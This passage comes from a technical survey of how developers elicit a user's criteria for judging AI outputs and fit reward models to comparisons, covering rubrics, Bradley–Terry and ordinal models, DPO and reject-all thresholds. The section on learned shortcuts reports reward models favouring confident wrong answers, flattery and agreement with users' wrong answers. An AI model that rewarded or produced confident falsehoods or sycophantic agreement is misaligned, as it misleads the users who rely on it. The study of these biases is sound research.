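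In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tried criticising the user's *rubric*, a written list of criteria used to judge outputs. Their rubric is a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality, and the user gives each criterion a weight. GPT-4.1 scores the table against a "rubric of rubrics", which covers whether the criteria fit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the wording is descriptive. The user can ask why the rubric got its score, why it didn't get a higher one, and what a better version would look like. The user can also apply the rubric to a piece of writing, see what scores well, and then edit the rubric.

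In one experiment, 36 people each designed two rubrics from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. Rubrics made with the full tool scored 86.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 for people who saw scores on the rubric of rubrics without explanations, and 78.4 for people who got an overall score and a general comment. These two groups could also ask a chatbot for help. The full tool did not make people faster.

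A language model gave these scores using the same rubric of rubrics that had guided the participants, and this overlap favours the full tool. The gap was similar when the model scored without the rubric of rubrics (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8). Two English tutors largely agreed with the model's scores for essays, but they didn't check its scores for rubrics. More importantly, a well-written rubric can still be wrong for its author, and the experiment did not measure whether the rubrics predicted their authors' verdicts.

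A second experiment, in which 48 people revised essays, is less relevant because nobody wrote their own criteria. Two of the three groups worked with a fixed published rubric, and the third saw only an overall score and general comments. Essays improved by 30.8 points with the full tool, 23.8 with an unexplained rubric and 16.2 with general comments, but the difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

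In the most relevant trial, which was also the smallest, six people wrote their own rubrics, applied them, and went back to revise them 1.9 times on average before they were satisfied. One noticed that a criterion called "organisation" was also producing grammar corrections, and narrowed it. Another found it valuable to use a rubric straight after writing it, because the flaws showed up at once, but felt overwhelmed by judging the rubric and the essay at the same time.

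### Asking how the criteria combine

A list of criteria also needs a rule for combining them, and people differ on this too. The surgeon who tried Attune wanted nested conditions, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant wanted to add two points for reflecting on personal experience and subtract one for each grammatical error.

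Many tools set the rule for combining criteria instead of leaving it to the user. iRULER's overall score is a weighted average. Suppose our user gives facts a weight of 40, decisions 40 and length 20, with five levels for each. A summary with a wrong date, which this user counts as an error, could get the lowest level for facts and the highest for everything else. It would score 68, while a summary with level 3 throughout would score only 60. In EvalGen, by contrast, an output fails if it fails any single check. One EvalGen participant wanted some criteria that an output must meet and others that it could fail. A developer can largely separate these two kinds of criteria by asking the user about each one, "Would you reject an otherwise good summary for this alone?"

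### Whether users discover criteria or outputs create them

Criteria drift may occur because users discover standards they already had, or because the outputs lead them to form new ones, as when people construct a preference on the spot. If users are discovering existing standards, their later grades are more accurate and the earlier ones need correcting. If they are forming new standards, a different batch of outputs would have led to different criteria, and the later grades are no more accurate than the earlier ones.

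Szymanski and colleagues found signs of both. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet, a dietitian added a rule against recommending it. The dietitian very likely disapproved of the diet already and hadn't thought to mention it. In other cases people seem to have picked up criteria from the answers. A dietitian who read an answer that began by calling a product a poor choice then required answers to give their verdict right away. Experts who had not mentioned layout started asking for bulleted lists after seeing answers that used them.

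The EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns fit the second explanation better. They kept the criterion but lowered the threshold to match what the model usually produced. Jeon and colleagues suggest that people judge an output against the one they expected, which would explain this change.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift is genuine, but they can't tell from their study because every participant read the same three answers to each request. A better test would show different outputs to two similar groups, then have both groups grade the same new outputs. If the outputs create the criteria, the groups' grades should differ in ways that reflect what each group saw earlier. With a single user, a developer can show a second, very different batch of outputs and check which criteria the user still applies.

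Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria. They compare the situation to a court, which keeps refining its standards as new cases arrive. This is plausible, but their sessions were too short to test it.

The two studies also support different advice about when to write criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write them before seeing any outputs, so that the outputs don't narrow their thinking. In the EvalGen study, the two participants who graded outputs first were glad they had, and one who didn't grade first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples. A developer can do both by asking the user for a short list first, then showing outputs and noting when each criterion appeared. If a late criterion merely describes something in the outputs, such as "uses bullet points", it is worth asking whether the user would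 reject a summary without it.

Criteria proposed by a model need the same scrutiny. Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria. The criteria mostly restated the request. After seeing the answers, the models described what the answers contained but added no rules about what was missing or wrong. Some of their criteria contradicted the experts'. A maths teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required the next steps as well. The study used 2024 models and a very simple prompt, and newer models may do better.

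### Letting a language model interview the user

A language model can ask a user whether something would be an error before it appears in any output. For example, it could ask our user, "If a summary records a decision but not who objected to it, is that an error?"

Li and colleagues tested the idea with 388 people and GPT-4. The subjects were which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes, using invented cases, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions. It then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. The researchers scored it by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

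The interviews beat people's own written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions for all three subjects, although the sample was too small to be sure about the moral questions. The interviews' advantage is modest, but people generally found them no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

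An interview could also change the user's views. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the final answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions. This is some reassurance about five-minute interviews, but they compared groups, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Some of the later work relies on simulated users. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to ask better questions, and its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, rose from 0.4 to 0.68. The simulated user's answers came from a written profile, so its criteria did not change during an interview. The result may therefore not carry over to people who are still making up their minds.

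Two newer test environments assess the questions more closely. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether each question relates to a requirement the user has implied but not stated. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) also checks for unclear and leading questions. Its judge model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of three experienced researchers, about as well as the researchers' ratings agreed with one another. Leading questions are a particular risk here, because "Shouldn't the action items come first?" may add a criterion the user never had.

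### When to stop, and what to regrade

One EvalGen participant suggested starting with 20 examples, which is sensible, but nobody tested that number. A developer can stop when a fresh, randomly chosen batch leads to no new criteria and no changes to old ones, though a small batch can miss rare faults. If a fault missing from the list occurs in a fraction *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing none in *n* outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 outputs with no new faults, we can be 95% confident only that such faults occur in fewer than 14% of outputs. After 60, we can be equally confident that they occur in fewer than 5%. The calculation covers only faults that the user would notice, so the user should have the transcript at hand to spot omissions.

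The developer should start again when the model, the prompt or the type of meeting changes. *PromptOps* (2026) describes *judge drift*, in which a fixed judge model's verdicts gradually move away from the standard people intended because the cases it judges have changed. This can happen even if the user's criteria stay the same.

After a change of criteria, the user rarely needs to regrade everything:

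- If the user adds a new kind of fault, only the outputs they accepted need another look, because a new fault can't make a rejected output better.
- If the user relaxes or drops a rule, only the outputs they rejected at least partly for that reason need another look.
- If the user rewords a rule so that it is stricter in some ways and looser in others, both groups do.

Suppose our user decides that leaving out a minor decision is fine. Summaries B and D both omit a decision, so the user looks at them again. B becomes acceptable if the decision it omits is minor, but D is still an error because it has a wrong date. A and C don't need regrading. This only works if the developer recorded a reason for each rejection.

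Hiding the old grades during regrading helps, since people may repeat them to be consistent. The developer should still keep those grades, along with the version of the criteria used at the time. Attune shows users which scores have changed after each edit. A developer can do the same with automatic checks by rerunning them on all the old outputs and showing the user only the outputs whose verdict has changed. If the user disagrees with a change, the new wording probably needs another edit.

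## Fitting a model to comparisons

A list of criteria rarely shows how much each fault matters, but comparisons between outputs can. Developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model to turn many of these comparisons into quality scores.

### From noisy scores to probabilities

Suppose the user perceives the quality score r(x, y) as r(x, y) + ε, where ε is noise that varies from one occasion to the next. Shown two outputs, y₁ and y₂, the user picks y₁ if r(x, y₁) + ε₁ is larger than r(x, y₂) + ε₂. If Δ is the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), this means the user picks y₁ when ε₂ − ε₁ is less than Δ.

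How often this happens depends on the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the Bradley–Terry model follows if each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below *t* is exp(−e^(−t)). For a given ε₁, the chance that the user picks y₁ is therefore exp(−e^(−(Δ + ε₁))). Averaging over all values of ε₁, with u = e^(−ε₁), gives:

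**P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)**

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 when the gap is zero. Thurstone's model, with its normally distributed noise, gives a curve of almost the same shape.

In Sun and colleagues' account, the noise comes from differences between annotators, each of whom is consistent but has a personal bias. With a single user, the noise is that user's own inconsistency. The formula is the same either way, so a preference rate of 82% could come from one user who picks A 82% of the time, or from 100 users of whom 82 always pick A. A developer who looks only at the pooled total can't tell these cases apart.

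### Estimating a gap by hand

Suppose our user compares summaries A and B 100 times and picks A in 82 of them. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of this record is proportional to:

**σ(Δ)⁸² · (1 − σ(Δ))¹⁸**

This is the *likelihood* of the gap Δ, and it is largest when σ(Δ) = 0.82. Solving for Δ gives ln(82/18), or about 1.5, which matches the scores of 1.0 and −0.5 in the example. Even with 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 1.0 to 2.0. If A had won all 100, the estimate would have been infinite, which is one reason developers often penalise very large scores.

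Now suppose the user also compares C with D 100 times and picks C 82 times. The estimated gap is again 1.5. However, the user would accept A but reject B, C and D. Because the two records are identical, the developer cannot tell from them which pair contains an acceptable summary.

### Training a reward model

In reward modelling, an output typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which users had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, over 26,000 comparisons per model. One comparison is far too little to estimate an output's score separately, so the developer needs a model that predicts scores from the text and uses each comparison to inform the scores of similar outputs.

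Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually build a reward model. They start with a trained language model, which converts the request and output into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama). The final layer normally uses this list to predict the next word. Developers replace that layer with one that computes a single weighted sum of the numbers, which is the estimate of r(x, y).

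In training, the model scores the two outputs in a pair separately, and the developer adjusts its weights to reduce the loss:

**loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )**

The sum runs over all *n* comparisons, and minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. If the user prefers A to B, the comparison contributes 0.69 to the sum when the model scores them equally, 0.20 when it scores A higher by 1.5, and 1.70 when it scores B higher by 1.5.

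Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The size of each push is the probability the model had given to the opposite result. The estimated gap is 1.5 because, at that gap, 82 pushes of 0.18 towards A balance 18 pushes of 0.82 towards B.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, supports reading the score gaps as probabilities. When a model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, its accuracy on new pairs closely followed the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. These results cover only outputs similar to the training data.

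### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model puts every output on one scale, so a big enough advantage on one criterion can make up for any fault on another. It also cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

A second assumption is that the noise is independent and has the same spread for every output. Independence easily fails when outputs are similar. Suppose a user picks B over A 18% of the time. If the developer adds a near-copy of A with one comma moved, the user would presumably still pick B about 18% of the time. The three-option version of the formula gives B only 10%, because it treats the copy's noise as independent of A's.

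The formula also assumes that the other options on the screen don't affect how the user compares any two. B and C give different launch dates, and a user who missed the meeting may not know which is right. Adding A, which agrees with B, makes C look wrong. The user should now favour B over C more strongly, but under the formula the user picks B 2.7 times as often as C whatever else is shown. Showing only two summaries at a time avoids this, though the user can still notice faults in one by comparing it with the other.

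### Comparisons with degrees of strength

Many datasets record how much better the winner was. The Anthropic project collected this information but used it only to drop the weakest preferences, treating the rest as equal. Others have changed the Bradley–Terry loss by hand to account for it. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried requiring the winner to lead by an extra 3 points if it was "significantly better", 2 if "better" and 1 if "slightly better".

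Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, point out that such numbers are arbitrary, and learn them from the data instead. In their ordinal model, the user perceives the gap with some noise and chooses a label according to the band it falls in. The bands are separated by cut-offs ζₖ, which the model learns together with the quality scores:

**P(label k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − Δ)**

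Here ζₖ is the upper edge of the band for label *k*. With illustrative cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the gap of 1.5 between A and B gives these probabilities:

| Label | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A is much better | Above 2 | 38% |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 15% |
| B is slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 9% |
| B is much better | Below −2 | 3% |

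The percentages for C and D are the same because the gap is the same. The learned cut-offs divide strengths of preference and do not mark errors, so our user can say that C is much better than D and still reject both.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets with seven labels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In one comparison on RewardBench, a standard test, the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly and the plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 wrongly. The ordinal model's mistakes were also smaller. It scored the wrong output higher by 0.501 on average, compared with 3.827 for the Bradley–Terry model. Some of this difference in margin may reflect scale, because the ordinal model's training includes a penalty that limits the size of its cut-offs and, indirectly, its scores.

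On 448 held-out comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the exact label in 29.7% of cases and came within one level in 72.5%. Fitting cut-offs to other reward models after training gave best results of 16.1% and 48.7%. The ordinal model's advantage in ranking outputs was less consistent. The best version overall, which uses the same cut-offs in both directions, had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and test.

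These results count against Xu and colleagues' assumption that the stated strength of a preference adds nothing once we know the winner. But the exact level may not matter much, so a user who isn't sure whether to choose "better" or "slightly better" needn't spend long deciding. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted some or all of the labels by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

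### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model but makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the usual goal of raising the reward without moving too far from the original model. They showed that, for any reward function r, the model that best meets this goal satisfies r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the output, λ sets how strongly training holds the new model near the original, and c(x) depends only on the request. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels c(x), since both outputs answer the same request, and leaves only probabilities that the developer can compute. For the gap of 1.5 between A and B, with λ = 1, the ratio of A's probability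 to B's should become about 4.5 times what it was in the original model. The trained model writes summaries more to the user's taste and contains an implied quality score, but again no threshold.

### What the compared pairs can teach

A reward model can learn from comparisons only about features that differ between the two outputs. If the score is a weighted sum of features, as Liu and colleagues describe it, then the gap between two outputs' scores is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, and a feature that is the same in both has no effect on it. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on those differences.

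The 200 comparisons in the example have this problem. Leaving length aside, suppose a summary loses *w* points for omitting a decision and *v* points for a wrong date. A and B differ only in the omission, and so do C and D, because both give the wrong date. Fitting the comparisons gives a *w* of about 1.5, but every value of *v* fits them equally well, including zero, so the reward model learns nothing about dates from them. It may still rank A above C because of what the language model learned earlier, but the user's choices don't support that ranking.

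If the developer had compared only A with D, the data would show that the two faults together cost about 4 points, but not how to divide them. Real data often comes close to this, because good outputs tend to be good in several ways at once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect. They took AI answers with ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions, and constructed a preference that gave the first a weight of one quarter and the second three quarters. They then varied how closely the two qualities were correlated in the training data:

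| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy on such pairs falls by less than two points. A correlation of 0.6 is also realistic, since the correlation across the whole dataset was 0.63.

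The same difficulty arises when a user's purpose is tied to the kind of request. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group of people who judged answers for helpfulness and another who judged them for harmlessness. When each group had seen only its own kind of request, all three reward models predicted its preferences on the other kind with less than 55% accuracy. Similarly, if our user has judged board minutes only for completeness and weekly catch-ups only for brevity, a developer can't infer how much the user dislikes long board minutes.

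Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling which features vary instead of using whatever pairs come up. For example, the developer could take an accurate summary, change one date and ask our user which version they prefer. The answer can exaggerate how much dates matter, because the user will probably be unusually consistent when the two texts are otherwise identical. To weigh a wrong date against a missing decision, the developer also needs pairs like B and C, where each summary has one of the two faults.

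### Learned shortcuts

Reward models often learn to reward features that merely accompany quality. *DynaCF* (2026) calls this *shortcut learning* and gives length, formatting and signs of confidence as typical examples. Complete summaries tend to be long, so if our user keeps choosing complete ones, a reward model could learn to favour length, although the user dislikes it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the source of such shortcuts in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three human judges. Across length, lists, jargon,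 flattery and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. Reward models differed from the judges more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because the judges liked lists too. A model's preference for a surface feature may match what the user wants, so the developer has to check before treating it as a fault.

Newer reward models still have these problems, and attempts to fix one can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477 on average. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised length so much that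 they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

All five models also favoured a confident tone, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers added this kind of hedge to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. In 2022, the Anthropic project's model had scored a confident but subtly wrong explanation of US elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The same bias could harm meeting summaries. If two speakers gave different launch dates, a good summary should mark the date as unclear, but a reward model might give a higher score to one that picks a date.

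Models can use agreement with the user as a shortcut too. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a pattern from the model's internal activity, with little loss of overall accuracy. This didn't work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

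Removing one shortcut may only strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less often correct on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. The penalty didn't affect multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the drop in accuracy on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement together on outputs from the newly trained system.

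Another remedy is to change the comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds ties to the training data, choosing those that most reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. For example, a tie between a long answer and a short one teaches the model that length by itself doesn't matter. That would be slightly wrong for our user, because a shorter summary with the same content is better. The developer should show the user a few such pairs and record which summary they choose, which would teach the model to prefer brevity without giving up completeness.

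## Finding where an output becomes unacceptable

A reward model fitted to comparisons can put four summaries in the right order without giving any sign that the user would reject all four. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Suppose a developer adds some amount c(x) to the score of every output for request *x*. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes:

**σ( [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )**

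The added amount cancels, so the old and new scores predict every comparison equally well. It also cancels when the user picks the best of several outputs, because every term in that formula is multiplied by exp(c(x)). With the example's scores (1.0 for A, −0.5 for B, −1.5 for C and −3.0 for D) and a threshold of 0, only A is acceptable. Adding 4 to every score would make all four acceptable, and subtracting 2 would make none acceptable, but no comparison could reveal the change.

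A reward model gives each output a score, but the comparison loss does nothing to make zero the threshold for acceptability. The level of the scores depends on the model's initialization and on side effects of training, such as penalties on large scores. It can also differ between requests, so a summary of a board meeting that scores 2.0 may be less acceptable than a summary of a weekly catch-up that scores 1.0.

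### Letting the user reject everything

The most direct remedy is to add a "neither" button. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) build a reward model around this *reject-all option*. They adapt the economist Daniel McFadden's models of choice, in which a shopper can also buy nothing. Rejecting everything is treated as one more option, and its score is the threshold τ(x).

Since only differences between scores affect choices, we can measure every score from the threshold. Call the result the *margin*, m(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ(x). It is positive for acceptable outputs and negative for errors. The choice probabilities are then:

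**P(user picks yᵢ) = exp(mᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(mⱼ))**

**P(user rejects all) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(mⱼ))**

The sums run over the outputs on offer. The 1 stands for the reject-all option, whose margin is zero by definition. Adding the same amount to every output's margin now changes the probabilities, because the 1 stays the same.

For our user, the formula gives these results:

| Offered | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both |
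|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| C or D | 18% | 4% | 79% |

In both rows, the user picks the first summary about 4.5 times as often as the second, which is all that comparisons alone could tell us. The last column separates the two pairs. Dividing the first formula by the second gives:

**mᵢ = ln [ P(user picks yᵢ) / P(user rejects all) ]**

The margin is therefore the log-odds of choosing an output over rejecting everything. For A it is ln(63/23), or 1.0, and for B it is ln(14/23), or −0.5. If these percentages came from 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for A would run from about 0.5 to 1.5. A would then be above the threshold, but how far above would remain uncertain.

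When each summary appears only once or twice, the developer trains a reward model to predict the margins from the text, by maximising:

**log-likelihood = Σ [ m(chosen option) − ln(1 + Σ exp(mⱼ)) ]**

The outer sum runs over the user's answers, and m(chosen option) is zero when the user rejects everything. An ordinary comparison pushes one score up and the other down by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. When the user rejects both A and B, training pushes A down by 0.63 and B down by 0.14, which are the probabilities the model had given them. When the user picks A, training pushes A up by 0.37 and B down by 0.14, so the average rises. Rho and Lee never estimate τ(x) separately, but the model can still learn that a user is stricter about board meetings if the data include enough answers about them.

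Near-copies distort these probabilities too. The model implies that our user would reject all of ten near-copies of C only 31% of the time. Rho and Lee consider this distortion tolerable for their setting, and it does less harm when the user sees only two outputs.

The developer also has to say what happens when a user chooses "neither". Extra work, such as a form to fill in after pressing the reject button, discourages rejections, while the promise that a colleague will write a better summary encourages them.

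### A test with simulated choices

Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews. They trained a small language model to write positive reviews, gave it the openings of 12,000 negative ones, and had it write two continuations of each. A sentiment model called RoBERTa, not a person, scored each continuation from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The researchers gave the reject-all option a score of 0, added random noise to all three scores, and recorded the option with the highest total as the choice. They used 10,000 of these choices to train the reward model.

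They then used the reward model for *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates *N* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. A false acceptance here is a winner that the reward model scored above zero but RoBERTa scored below zero. As *N* went from 1 to 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average quality of the winners improved.

Picking the candidate with the highest score favors those the reward model overestimates. Suppose every candidate for a difficult request is bad, and the reward model has a 2% chance of wrongly scoring each one above zero. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one of 32 candidates scores above zero.

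Rho and Lee therefore raise the bar as *N* grows. They collect the reward model's scores on requests where the system almost never produces anything acceptable. If F(t) is the share of these scores at or below *t*, the bar t_N for *N* candidates satisfies:

**F(t_N)^N = F(0)**

If 98% of the scores are below zero, the threshold for 32 candidates is the score that 99.94% fall below. The chance that any of the 32 exceeds it is 2%, the same as the chance that a single candidate scores above zero. In the experiment, the system generated 16 continuations and stopped if the best one scored above 0.60. Otherwise it generated 16 more and required a score above 0.75. A version tuned for speed kept the threshold at zero throughout.

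| | Best of 32 | Raised bar | Tuned for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| False alarms | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Accepted outputs that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |

Raising the threshold cut false acceptances by 70% but made false alarms more than seven times as common. The fast version cut the average running time by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but was no more reliable than ordinary best-of-32. The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, but the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the counts.

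These results don't show that the method works with people. The simulated choices followed the same formula that the reward model assumes, and the threshold was the same for every request. Sentiment is also easier to detect from the text than a missing decision. Rho and Lee don't report results for a reward model trained on comparisons alone, so we can't tell how much the reject-all answers contributed. The problem with best-of-N selection applies beyond this experiment, because any imperfect reward model will overestimate some bad outputs.

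Real annotators may disagree about when to reject every reply. In a check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators selected all the acceptable replies in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 88% of individual replies. But of the 46 situations in which at least one annotator rejected every reply, both did so in only 20.

### Keeping the rejections in the data

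Some projects let annotators reject all the responses, then discard those votes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, but excluded these votes from the data. They did not let annotators call two responses equally good, because they wanted annotators to look closely for small differences. For the larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped a comparison if even one of its three to five annotators chose "neither".

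This is reasonable if the aim is to rank outputs, but it discards the most direct evidence about the threshold. Even if the researchers had kept the votes, the label would set the threshold too low for our user, who can easily say that B is better than C but rejects both. A developer should word the option as "I wouldn't accept either of these".

Rejections may also be rare. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a recent public contest between AI models, 129 of 1,291 valid votes were "both are bad". A developer might be tempted to duplicate the rejections until they make up half the data, but Rho and Lee warn that this shifts the threshold. If Q is an option's true share of the answers and H is its share after rebalancing, the model learns:

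**m′(x, yᵢ) = m(x, yᵢ) + ln(Hᵢ / Qᵢ) − ln(H₀ / Q₀)**

The subscript 0 marks the reject-all option. Suppose the user picks each of two summaries 40% of the time and rejects both 20% of the time, and the developer changes these shares to 25%, 25% and 50%. Every margin then falls by 1.39, so A drops from 1.0 to about −0.4 and now looks like an error. The ranking hasn't changed, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the developer instead deletes all the rejections, H₀ becomes zero, the shift becomes infinite, and every output looks acceptable.

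A developer who knows the original shares can subtract the shift after training. Selecting summaries before the user answers doesn't cause this bias, so the developer can still include many borderline ones.

### Other ways to fix the level

Asking for a verdict on each output gives more information about the threshold than asking for a favourite. If our user can choose A, B or "neither" and picks A, we learn that A is acceptable but not whether B is. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 people judged each reply separately in 321 sets of three, and accepted 625 of the 963 replies. Asking for one favourite per set would have identified at most 321 acceptable replies.

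A reward model can learn from verdicts and comparisons together. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label AI answers as safe or harmful and also say which of two answers was more harmful. They added a term to the Bradley–Terry loss for each label. In our notation, this term is −ln σ(m) for an accepted output and −ln σ(−m) for a rejected one. This is equivalent to comparing each output with an imaginary one exactly on the threshold. Their models put between 85% and 96% of answers on the correct side of zero.

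Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because *k* outputs produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels. For example, if a user accepts five summaries that all start with a score of zero, the worst one loses four comparisons, and each pushes its score down by 0.5. Its single label pushes the score up by only 0.5, so the summary falls below the threshold even though the user accepted it.

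The arithmetic is right if each label counts once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison includes the labels of both outputs. The worst summary's score is then pushed up four times as well as down four times, and the labels outweigh the comparisons once the scores begin to separate. A developer combining labels and comparisons should give the labels enough weight and check that labelled outputs end up on the correct side of zero.

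Ratings can also set the threshold, if the developer knows which ratings mean "unacceptable". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, with 1 to 3 for bad outputs, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. Training with these three labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2% on one test. The developer still has to find out whether the user accepts "normal" outputs. Comparisons remain useful, since the HelpSteer2 annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

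A developer who already has comparisons can add a few outputs labelled acceptable or unacceptable, called *anchors*. Suppose a reward model scores four summaries, A at 11.0, B at 9.5, C at 8.5 and D at 7.0. The order is right, but the zero point is arbitrary. If the user accepts A and rejects B, the threshold for acceptability is probably between 9.5 and 11.0. A verdict on a summary that scores about 10.2 would halve that range. Since the user may make a mistake on any one summary, the developer should ask about several in the range and fit a logistic curve to the verdicts.

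Anchors for one kind of request may not work for another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, faced this problem with search results. A language model scored documents against others for the same query, which gave a fine ranking but no common scale across queries. It then answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether the document directly answered the query. Because the questions were the same for every query, the researchers could use the answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto one scale:

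**common score = (stretch for this query) × (comparison score) + (shift for this query)**

The order within each query stayed the same, but the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The stretch varied about threefold across most queries, so a shift alone would not have removed all of the mismatch. For our user, the shared questions could include "Does the summary record every decision?" These questions would put the summaries of all meetings on one scale of quality, but the developer would still need the user's verdicts to find the threshold for an acceptable summary, which may be higher for board meetings.

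### When the threshold moves

A user's threshold for an acceptable output can change while their ranking of outputs stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote "both are bad". The researchers looked only at models whose versions had not changed.

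For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend, so a developer who looked only at which model won would have missed the rise in "both are bad" votes.

The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for language, subject and difficulty, so harder prompts alone probably don't explain it. Individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, so the higher standards of new voters can't explain all of it either. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "individuals" may be several people. Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as better models appeared, which fits Jeon and colleagues' idea that people judge an output against the one they expected.

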